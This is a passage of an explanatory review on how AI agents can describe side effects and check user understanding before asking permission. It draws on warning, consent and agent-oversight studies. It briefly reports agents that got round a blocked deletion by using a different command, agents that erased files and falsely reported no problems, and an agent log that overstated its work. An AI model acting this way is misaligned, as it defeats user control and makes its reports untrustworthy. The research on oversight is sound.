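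The remaining 8.3 points are the difference between the log and the ledger, which differed only in how they arranged the facts. This difference is uncertain. After adjusting for the task, workflow length and differences between people, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced mistaken approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval, which very probably contains the true difference, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger's advantage in comprehension was also uncertain, at 5.1 points with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8.

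The evidence for faster decisions was a little stronger. People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). They found the two about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the conventional prompt. A good description of consequences still takes time and effort to read, even if someone else has put the facts together.

The share of correct decisions rose from 68.3% with the first interface to 80.8% with the last, while approvals of harmless requests fell by only about 6 points. The drop in mistaken approvals therefore did not come mainly from people refusing requests indiscriminately. But the researchers could not rule out that the ledger blocks somewhat more legitimate work than the log.

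The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. With both the log and the ledger, people approved 7 of 30 such requests. Suppose an agent copies salaries into a spreadsheet, turns the spreadsheet into a chart and puts the chart into a public presentation. A single sentence about the presentation may be too short to show the user how the salaries got there. The researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation for these cases.

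The researchers describe the results as exploratory because the volunteers were unpaid and the analysis was not registered in advance. Half of the requests were bad, which is far more than a user would normally see. The volunteers also judged requests against a restriction the researchers had written, so they did not have to work out whether they themselves would mind the auditor seeing the invoices. The experiment is therefore evidence about describing effects, not about helping people decide what those effects mean to them.

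### Safer choices without better understanding

In that experiment, comprehension rose as mistaken approvals fell. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues found in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) that one can happen without the other. They redesigned Chrome's warning that someone might be intercepting the connection to a website. They wanted people to understand the warning, or at least to leave the site.

The old text mentioned a "security certificate" and an untrusted issuer. The new text warned that attackers might be trying to steal information from the site, "for example, passwords, messages, or credit cards". The researchers wrote the new text at about the reading level of a newspaper and moved the technical explanation behind a button marked "Advanced".

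A survey with 7,537 responses tested how well people understood the new warning text compared with the warnings of four existing browsers. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the only other option was that the computer might get malware. The new text raised the share of correct answers from 37.7% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing.

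Respondents also answered a question about what a hacker might see if the warning appeared on a bank's website. With both the old and the new Chrome text, 18% chose bank statements, the intended answer. More than 60% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. These respondents overestimated the danger, which may make them cautious but does not give them an accurate basis for a decision.

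Felt and colleagues then tried the warnings on users of early versions of Chrome. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the appearance, they put the new text into both the old design and a new one. The new design had a bright blue button for returning to safety and hid the option to continue behind "Advanced".

| Text | Design | People who did not continue to the site |
|---|---|---|
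| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The clearer text barely changed what people did, but the new design nearly doubled the share who stayed away. After Google released the grey version to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the warning's novelty does not explain the result.

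A designer could do the same for the shared folder by displaying a large "Keep the files" button and putting deletion behind an extra click. Websites use this technique in the opposite direction, to get people to accept cookies. It would prevent some mistaken approvals, but it would also stop deletions that the user wanted. A browser can recommend leaving because that is nearly always the safe choice, but an agent asking about a side effect needs the user's judgment. The designer also couldn't tell from a fall in approvals whether users had understood the question.

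Felt and colleagues attribute the poor comprehension to conflicting advice. A warning should be short and free of jargon, but also specific and complete, and a single paragraph can't be all of these. They suggest that a longer or more technical text, or a warning tailored to the situation, might work better. The ledger's statement was tailored, since it named the origin of a particular file. This may partly explain why its readers scored better on comprehension than the survey respondents who read a general warning about attackers, although the two studies asked different questions. The ledger's readers also spent about 20 minutes on the task, while the survey respondents were answering a single question to get into a website. Real warnings may get even less attention, since Chrome users made half of their decisions within 2.1 seconds.

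Later designers kept both goals. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes a new Firefox warning with plainer language and a section headed "What can you do about it?" The stated aims were for users to understand the situation and to make the safe choice, especially if they do not fully understand it. An agent's prompt could use the same heading, because a user who learns that 40 files belong to other people also needs to know what to do.

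### Reversibility and other people

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) is a useful starting point for deciding what to mention. It sorts the consequences of actions in mobile apps into ten general categories, based on workshops with 12 specialists in AI and interface design. The categories include effects on the user, effects on other people, how long an effect lasts, whether repeating the action changes anything, and whether the user can check that it worked.

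Reversibility turned out to be more complicated than a choice between yes and no. The workshops distinguished five cases:

| How the user can undo the action | Example |
|---|---|
| At once, in a single step | Switching dark mode off again |
| In several steps | Restoring a deleted account after proving ownership |
| Only within a time limit | Withdrawing a message within two minutes |
| Differently at each stage | Cancelling an order before or after it ships |
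| Only with outside help | Asking customer service to restore an account |

Undoing an action can also leave traces. In one of the paper's examples, someone reverses an edit to a shared document, but the edit remains in the history. An agent that tells the user "You can undo this" would mislead them about what colleagues can still read. A better description would be "You can restore the old text at any time, but colleagues will still be able to see this version in the history."

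Two trained annotators who independently classified recorded actions agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, although they agreed on the overall seriousness of the action 95.0% of the time. So a label such as "reversible" may mean different things to the designer who writes it and the user who reads it. It is safer to state how the user could undo the change, how long they would have to do so, and what would remain afterwards. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that permission requests make reversibility clearer. One practitioner they interviewed worried about deletion and relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable.

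The agent should mention effects on other people separately, because the user may be thinking only of their own files. The classification covers altering shared content, sharing someone's data without their consent, and changing how others see the user. For the shared folder, the agent can say who created the files and who has access, then offer to ask those people.

Some effects also appear late. One workshop participant accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and did not notice at first, though the change affected her learning for a long time. An agent could mention when an effect will become noticeable: "The files will go today, but your colleagues may not notice until they next need one."

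An agent cannot include all of this every time. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that sends its user dozens of updates about social media posts, and the user overlooks a notice that it has moved one post to the day of a sensitive event. They suggest that agents say little about steps the user expects and more about steps that would surprise them, and ask permission for actions that use up resources, cannot be undone or might go against the user's wishes. In the shared folder, the user expects the agent to remove old drafts but not the 40 files by other people, so the request should mention those files first. Organising requests by everyday consequences, such as spending, sending and deleting, also gives users categories they can recognise. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses such categories for standing rules.

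### How likely the harm is

A person deciding about the hall door needs to know whether pets get out often or hardly ever. If the agent says "There is a 2% chance that a pet will get out," the person can't tell what the 2% refers to. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. It means that it rains on about 30% of the days with such a forecast, but many thought that it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region.

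A frequency makes the comparison explicit: "Out of every 100 times that I clean with the door open, a pet gets out about twice." But this wording can also make a risk seem greater. In 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When the clinicians read that similar patients had a 20% chance of becoming violent, 21% refused. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused. The usual explanation is that "20 out of every 100" brings violent individuals to mind, while "20%" remains abstract.

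Making a harm easier to picture may help when users tend to overlook the side effect, but it could frighten them out of a sensible choice when the harm is very rare. A robot can reduce that risk by saying both how often the harm happens and how often it doesn't ("about twice in every 100 cleanings, and not in the other 98"), and by using the same total whenever it compares options.

People seem able to judge relative likelihood roughly without numbers. Felt and colleagues asked one group how likely a hacker was to see their bank balance if they ignored a warning while paying bills, and another how likely a hacker was to see which films they had watched. People rated the first as more likely, whichever warning text they read. Felt and colleagues had hoped for this result because banks run their websites carefully, so a warning there is less likely to be a false alarm. But people may simply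 have thought hackers are more interested in banks.

Often the agent can't give a meaningful probability. If it asks to delete a folder it has never deleted before, "a 3% chance that somebody needs a file" would be a guess presented as a measurement. It can describe the evidence instead: "Nobody has opened these files for two years, but a current project page links to three of them." The user may not be able to turn this into a probability either, but will know which three files to check.

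### What happens after a no

A prompt that describes only the deletion leaves out what happens if the user says no. A user who imagines that the computer will stop working without more storage may approve the deletion for a bad reason. The agent could explain, "If you say no, I will keep everything. At the current rate, the folder will be full in about three weeks." This also lets the user know there is time to ask a colleague.

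A user who says no may object to deleting the 40 files, to deleting anything without a backup, or to freeing up storage at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. This matters because agents can reach the same result in other ways. In some of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent that could not delete something with its built-in tool deleted it with a different command. Reply buttons such as "Keep other people's files", "Archive instead" and "Don't remove anything" would let users say what they object to, rather than only block one command.

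### Showing the result before it counts

An agent can sometimes make the change provisionally and let the user look at the result. Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS that does this for files. The agent works as usual, but YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of the files the agent has modified, deleted or renamed, and can then accept or discard the changes.

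This gets around the difficulty with "python3 setup.py". The agent can run the program and the system can list what it did to the files, so nobody has to predict its effects. Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight of them, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it without help. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but they remained provisional, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without it, and interrupted the user less.

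A list of changed files describes a command's effects, but the user still has to work out what those effects mean. If the list has two hundred file names in alphabetical order, the user could miss the contract almost as easily as when reading the original command. A preview for nonexperts would have to group the files, put other people's work at the top and let the user open a file before deciding.

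Some effects also happen the moment the agent acts. Once an agent has read a password or sent an email, nobody can take the information back, which is why YoloFS still asks before it lets the agent read sensitive files. A household robot can try out even fewer of its actions before committing to them. It could show the owner a floor plan with its route, the open door and the way to the street, but it can't let the cat out as a test and then undo it.

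### Consequences the agent has not foreseen

When an agent can't safely try out a change, it has to predict the result, and its description can only be as accurate as that prediction. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) argues that agents need a "forward model", which predicts the state an action will lead to, including indirect effects, before the agent acts. According to the paper, most agents based on language models lack one. Some of these agents instead prompt the language model to describe what would happen.

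Training can improve these predictions. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to predict how a computer would respond to its commands, and its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. But side effects are often several steps away from the action. A model can easily predict the deletion of a contract, while the harm comes months later when a colleague looks for it. If the errors were independent, the model would get three predictions in a row right only about 48% of the time (0.783 × 0.783 × 0.783).

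Agents can look further ahead, but this takes much more computation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes shallow lookahead as computationally light but short-sighted, while the number of possible futures grows exponentially with each further step. Agents may also lack foresight even with a simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents try out actions in a simulator before committing to them, and found that they failed to use it effectively to look ahead.

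Imagining more doesn't necessarily give an agent new information. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents in a simulated household and found that much of the benefit of imagining outcomes came from restating what the agent already knew. A robot with no record of a cat is therefore unlikely to discover one by imagining the door open for longer. According to the paper, an agent that trusts its own optimistic simulations may also cause side effects.

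Agents often fail to notice harm they have caused. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that there had been no problems. A description based on the agent's own account could therefore be easy to read but wrong.

Independent records help, but they have gaps too. When tested separately on 120 requests that broke a restriction, the Cumulative Consent Ledger's recording program flagged 107, missed seven and reported that it did not have enough evidence for the other six. With part of its records removed, it caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. A user who reads a clear statement in one of the missed cases may trust it and stop looking, and explanations can leave people more confident than they should be. The paper on the ledger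 recommends testing it with deliberately wrong statements to see whether people catch them.

They also kept "unknown" separate from "allowed", so that missing evidence did not count as a sign of safety. When records were incomplete, refusing every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. They suggest passing such cases to a person and stating what is missing. For the shared folder, the agent might write: "I have checked who created these files and when anyone last opened them. I could not check whether people outside the team use them." The user then knows whom to ask, which they would not learn from a disclaimer that is true of every request, such as "This action may have other effects".

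## How to tell whether the user has understood

An agent can't check a user's understanding by asking "Do you understand what will happen?", because users who have misunderstood can sincerely answer yes.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a medical procedure and eight questions about it. On average, people answered 6.8 questions correctly and rated their own understanding at 4.2 out of 5. But the correlation between ratings and scores was 0.35, so ratings would explain only about an eighth of the variation in scores. Part of the mismatch may be due to an easy test, since most scores were near the top. Willingness to sign the consent form did not indicate comprehension either, since people who said they would sign did not score significantly higher than people who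 would not.

The gap tends to be wider when people judge how well they understand how something works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their method. People rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question about how the thing worked and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell, by about half a standard deviation according to a later estimate. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or recipes.

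According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, one reason people overestimate their understanding may be that they feel they already know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI system about. This illusion could also grow if they mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

Side-effect questions are often about mechanisms, such as how a file deleted in one person's window also disappears from everyone else's. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. Someone who has deleted thousands of files may therefore feel sure about what happens to a colleague's copy.

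### Reasons that explain nothing

A request can also seem well explained when it isn't. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in which a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

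The original experiment doesn't support a broad claim about the special power of the word "because", and *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* criticises popular writers for making one. When the researcher had 20 pages to copy, the empty reason made no difference: 24% of people agreed when she gave it, 24% when she gave no reason, and 42% when she said she was in a rush. The experiment was also small, with 120 people divided among six versions of the request. In a partial replication by Valerie Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), people complied less when the reason was something the speaker could control, so they must have been paying some attention to it.

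Leaving a door open for 20 minutes probably seems like a small favour, so the owner may agree even if the agent gives an empty reason. "May I leave the hall door open, because I need it open while I clean?" sounds like an explanation, but the owner learns nothing from it about the street or the cat.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested empty explanations in a diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. For lunch, it recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people got no explanations. Another ten got empty ones, for example that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The other ten got real explanations, which mentioned calories and the system's certainty level.

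Both kinds of explanation led to similar trust ratings, which were mostly higher than those given without an explanation. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. All four who had seen empty explanations said they had put the algorithm's recommendation ahead of the mother's preferences. Their mistake resembles a mistaken approval because they knew the relevant fact and set it aside, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions and everyone had a background in IT.

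Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, where people had to say whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. People can form an opinion about a song by listening to it, but few have one about a diet algorithm. A nonexpert whose agent asks about a search index is more like the diet app's users.

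Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with empty ones, as well as with none. A designer could test a permission prompt this way. If "I need to delete these files because they have to be removed" gets as many mistaken approvals as the full description, users aren't using the information in the description.

### Explanations that increase agreement

Even a real explanation can persuade people of something false. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews user studies in which an AI system explained its predictions by giving rules or similar examples. These explanations often made people rely more on the predictions, including wrong ones (which researchers call overreliance), and did not significantly improve people's performance. However, the review also cites a survey that found inconsistent results across such studies.

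Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that overreliance isn't inevitable. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the effort of accepting its answer, so an explanation should help if it makes checking much easier. In the shared folder, the user can check "A current project page links to these three files" in seconds if it comes with a button to open each one, while "These files are no longer needed" gives them nothing to check.

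Making the agent's answers easier to check was not enough in a later experiment with a web-browsing agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that listed a task's requirements and marked each with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also stated the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the relevant screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and an ordinary log of the agent's steps for the other four.

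When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the log. But their overall accuracy was nearly the same (77% and 73%), and the reported averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the log. The study had so few people that the true difference in confidence could be close to zero.

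The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. In an earlier study by the same team, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. So an explanation has to make it easier to check the agent's account against something else, such as the cart itself.

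An agent also can't assume that a user who clicks through the details is checking the right thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. People readily noticed a problem if the defect caused a visible failure. If it didn't, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some had run general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some had seen evidence of it and misread it. Many side effects are similarly silent. For example, no error appears when a colleague's contract disappears from a folder.

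### Asking the user to restate the consequence

Doctors face the same false confidence when they ask patients for consent. Many rely on "Do you have any questions?", which helps only patients who know what they have missed. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirm participants' understanding, most by inviting questions. The paper also cites an analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, nearly 83% of which contained no confirmation of understanding.

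Teach-back is a more demanding check. The clinician explains something, asks the patient to explain it back, corrects any misunderstanding and checks again. Seely, Higgs and colleagues tested it with 34 volunteers who played patients about to have their gallbladder removed (*The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, 2022). An agent could begin the check as the medical students playing the surgeons did, with "I want to make sure I explained this to you well", which puts the responsibility on the speaker and makes the request feel less like an exam.

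Volunteers who explained the operation back scored 8.4 out of 10 on a quiz, compared with 7.4 for the others, and their appointments took about two and a half minutes longer. Only five of the 34 volunteers knew that diarrhoea is common after the operation, and all five had explained it back. But everyone was told to agree to the surgery, so the experiment could not show whether better understanding changes anyone's decision.

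The effect was smaller in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), a trial with 575 real patients at seven US hospitals for veterans. According to *Patient Perceptions of Surgical Informed Consent*, the software did not let patients sign until they had satisfactorily restated the key points. This served half the purpose of such a check, which is to stop people from agreeing too early. Patients who restated the points scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for patients who had the standard procedure, and the process took 2.6 minutes longer. Periop Leader (2010), a trade publication, reports a further analysis in which the time spent on consent had the strongest effect on comprehension. Restating had a weaker effect once the researchers accounted for time, so some of the benefit may have come from talking for longer.

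People can also pass a restatement test by repeating the robot's words. If a robot says "I will leave the hall door open for 20 minutes" and the owner replies "You'll leave the hall door open for 20 minutes", her reply shows only that she heard the sentence. The robot should instead ask about consequences, with a question such as "What could happen while the door is open?"

Software would then have to judge the answer. A clinician can tell that "she'd be off like a shot" refers to the cat, but some of the small language models in Pathak and Krishna's experiment did much worse when people answered in ordinary language. If the agent isn't sure what the user meant, it should not treat the answer as evidence that the user has understood.

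### Short questions and predictions

Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to help people understand a study before they join it. Longer discussions improved comprehension by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.84). Better consent forms had a pooled effect of 1.73 standard deviations, which seems too high, since only 41% of the new forms produced a significant improvement and several raised scores by just two or three percentage points.

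Only three of the 54 used questions with feedback, too few to combine their results. One showed a clear benefit, with older volunteers who repeated a quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong scoring 89%, compared with 69% for the others, though practice with the questions may have helped. In the other two, patients with mental illness scored about ten points higher, but the studies had only 24 and 32 people, so the difference could have been due to chance. Later trials of consent to medical treatment have been more favourable to checks with feedback, although many had a high risk of bias.

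Users may answer factual questions correctly without understanding the consequences. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, people answered about 90% of factual questions correctly, whether they had watched a video or read a form. Only about 35% correctly answered the one question that required them to draw a conclusion from the facts. That question may just have been badly written, but the gap is large enough to make a quiz about facts look risky. If an agent asks "How many files will I delete?", a user could answer correctly without realising that a colleague will lose a contract. "What will your colleagues see when they next open the folder?" requires the user to work out the consequence.

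The second question also asks for a prediction, which the agent can compare with the real outcome. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested both restating and predicting with people who mostly had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants imagined lending money through a website where an AI system predicted each borrower's risk of default. Coloured cells showed which facts about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 7 at several points:

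| Rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not tested | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the system's answers | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation made people significantly less confident only when a moderator was present. Making predictions had no such effect in either group. Online, people became much less confident only when they saw their results, and they then rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. They had got an average of 2.7 of eight predictions right, compared with 1.9 expected from guessing.

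A user at home is more like the online group because nobody is watching. If an agent asks the user to restate or predict something but gives no feedback, the user may stay just as confident as before. The agent has to show the user what they got wrong. Before deleting files, for example, it could ask what colleagues will see, then open a preview of the folder as it would look after the deletion.

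These checks took far longer than answering a permission prompt. Writing the explanation took 10.9 minutes on average with a moderator and 6.7 minutes online, and making the eight predictions took 7.1 and 3.3 minutes. One question about one folder would be much quicker, perhaps half a minute, but nobody in these studies timed a check that short.

### Making people wait

An agent can also disable the "Allow" button for a few seconds or ask for the user's own view before it gives a recommendation. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them with 199 people making decisions about food with help from an AI. Depending on the design, people had to wait for the AI's suggestion, make their own choice first or click to see the suggestion. Taken together, these measures reduced overreliance compared with showing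 the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

A pause is the easiest check to keep short because the designer sets its length, but it doesn't direct the user's attention to anything. An owner who hasn't thought of the cat could wait ten seconds for the button to light up and still not think of it. Asking for her own view first seems more useful: "Before I suggest anything, is there a reason to keep the hall door shut today?"

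### What to do with "I don't know"

A check is only useful if the agent can deal with someone who fails it or admits to being unsure.

If the user answers "I don't know", the agent should first treat the feature as locked. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the agent already does this before asking, so the answer makes nothing less safe. The agent's next step should depend on what the user doesn't know.

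| What is missing | The hall door | The shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| What the change involves | Explain that the door leads to the street and will stay open for 20 minutes | Explain that the files will disappear for everyone |
| A fact that someone else knows | Ask the owner's partner whether the cat is indoors | Ask the people who created the files |
| A fact that nobody knows yet | Try it with the cat shut in the bedroom | Move the files to an archive for a month |
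| Whether the user minds | Keep the door shut | Keep the files |

A short trial run still has to remove the danger. Opening the door for two minutes instead of 20 doesn't make the action reversible, because a cat can get through in a few seconds. Archiving is reversible only if colleagues can find the archive and the agent doesn't empty it without asking again.

Suppose the robot asks whether it may leave the hall door open, and the owner says, "I don't know, is that a problem?" The robot keeps the door shut and explains, "It opens onto the street, and I'll be in the kitchen for part of the time, so I won't see who goes through." It then asks who or what could get out. If she says "Oh, the cat," she has understood, and the robot can offer to wait until the cat is in the bedroom. If she says "Nobody," the robot can't tell whether she is right, because it has no record of who lives there. It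 can check whether she has understood that the door leads to the street and how long it will be open. Its question may also remind her of the cat, but if she still forgets, the robot will treat her as having understood.

If the user is still unsure, the robot should say what it will do if she doesn't give permission: "I'll leave the door shut and skip the strip of floor behind it." It should not keep explaining until she says yes, because after one explanation and one more question, her answer is more likely to reflect how patient she is than whether she has understood.

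### Which questions justify a check

At two and a half minutes each, ten teach-back conversations a day would take 25 minutes, which may be longer than cleaning the hall. A check is worth making if it prevents more harm than the trouble it causes:

chance that a yes is mistaken × share of mistakes the check catches × loss from a mistaken yes > effort of the check

In the earlier example, a cleaner hall was worth 1 to the owner, and opening the door with the cat loose was worth −3 on average, so a mistaken yes leaves her 3 worse off than keeping the door shut. If one yes in five is mistaken and a check catches half of the mistakes, the check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3. She should accept it only if it bothers her less than losing about a third of the benefit of a clean hall. One short question might bother her that little, but a long conversation wouldn't. If the mistake would dirty a carpet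 that she can clean in a minute, a loss of 0.1, the check is worth only 0.01. These figures are invented, but the answer depends much more on the size of the loss than on the exact rate of mistakes.

An agent should check understanding when a user approves a standing rule, even if it wouldn't for a single use. Permission to open the door at each of the next 100 cleanings multiplies the possible loss by up to 100, but the check takes no longer. The agent should also check before doing anything that would cause a permanent loss or affect people who aren't there to object, particularly if the user has never approved anything similar and the agent has most of the facts. Deleting 40 files that belong to other people, unlike moving a chair, meets all of these conditions.

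None of the agent and robot experiments described so far required users to pass such a check before the agent could act. The November 2026 approval experiment measured comprehension but did not make approval depend on it, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave cognitive forcing functions to future work. Chromik and colleagues come closest, but their participants were learning how a prediction system worked and did not have to approve its actions.

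The medical results are therefore the best available guide to the size of the benefit, and they suggest modest gains for a couple of minutes' work. The benefit could be smaller with agents, because patients take surgery seriously and have a clinician in front of them. It could also be larger, because a patient has to remember a dozen facts about an operation, while the cat's owner has to think of only one. A trial with agents would have to measure mistaken approvals as well as quiz scores, and leave people free to say no.

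## What happens when the questions keep coming

If a robot asks its owner every day whether it may leave the hall door open, she will probably think about the question for the first few days. After a month, she has stopped listening and says yes before the robot finishes asking, though she could still judge the question if she paid attention. She may well say yes just as quickly on the day a friend visits with a toddler.

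Psychologists call this decline in attention "habituation". *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, gives the usual explanation. When people first see a prompt, they form a mental model of it. They then unconsciously compare each later prompt with that model. If the prompt seems to match, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the prompt itself.

People who see the same question repeatedly can miss a change that they would otherwise have understood. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. A user who has approved the deletion of temporary files 40 times could easily approve a 41st request that names the shared folder.

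Habituation to warnings starts early. In *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, Schneier quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning. Vance and colleagues tracked brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week, and found that attention to warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. Lower brain activity does not prove that people make worse decisions, so they also measured behaviour in a second experiment. People installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks and saw warnings about what each app could access. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less often.

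### Why rare dangers get through

People also miss dangers because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the answer is almost always "nothing there", people learn to give it quickly.

Careful reading also takes a lot of time for each danger it catches. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous and each prompt takes 20 seconds to read properly, a user has to read for more than an hour to catch one dangerous request. Someone who approves everything saves that hour and is right 199 times out of 200. These numbers are invented, but they show why telling users to be more careful is unlikely to work for long.

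A high approval rate is not evidence of carelessness. A user who approves 97 prompts out of 100 may have read them all and refused the only three bad ones, or may have refused three at random. To find out, researchers have to include requests they know are bad and count how many people refuse them.

### Lessons from phones and browsers

Phone makers faced this problem long before agent developers did. In the early 2010s, the last page before installing an Android app listed everything the app would be able to do, and the user could only accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in a coffee shop to test whether people noticed and understood these lists.

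Without mentioning security, the interviewers asked people to install a coupon app on their own phones and watched what they looked at. Of the 24 people who had installed apps unaided before, four looked at the permissions. Another ten did not look but knew the permissions list was there, and the remaining ten were unaware of it. In the survey, a similar share of respondents (17.5%) said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

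Three of the ten people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps displayed one. One woman gradually stopped worrying about apps tracking her location because so many asked to.

Comprehension was poor too. In the survey, 302 people each answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only eight got all three right. Overall, 21% of answers were completely correct, with every correct option ticked and no wrong ones, though 53% included at least one correct option. Some of the confusion came from the labels. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it let the app make calls.

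The lists did help some people. A fifth of the interviewees could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Research on browsers soon showed that users don't always ignore security prompts, although many readers had taken the study as further evidence that they do.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing. Depending on the browser, people continued to the site after 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They continued after 33% of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, but after 70.2% of Chrome's. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues report a similar result for malware warnings, with Chrome users clicking through about a fifth of them.

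Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher rates, partly because participants had little to lose. In one of the studies that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. In another, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those logging in to their own account did.

The browser data also showed signs of habituation. In Chrome, people clicked through the most common connection error 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for an expired certificate, and they clicked faster. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt suspected that this repetition contributed to Chrome's high rate and planned to test the idea.

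Nearly all the malware warnings were about real threats, whereas most of an agent's prompts are about harmless actions and may come every few minutes. The encouraging browser results therefore probably apply only to agents that rarely ask, and do so mostly when an action could cause harm.

### What software developers approve

Coding agents already show users many prompts. The largest published set of figures on how people respond comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement by Anthropic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Its users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them.

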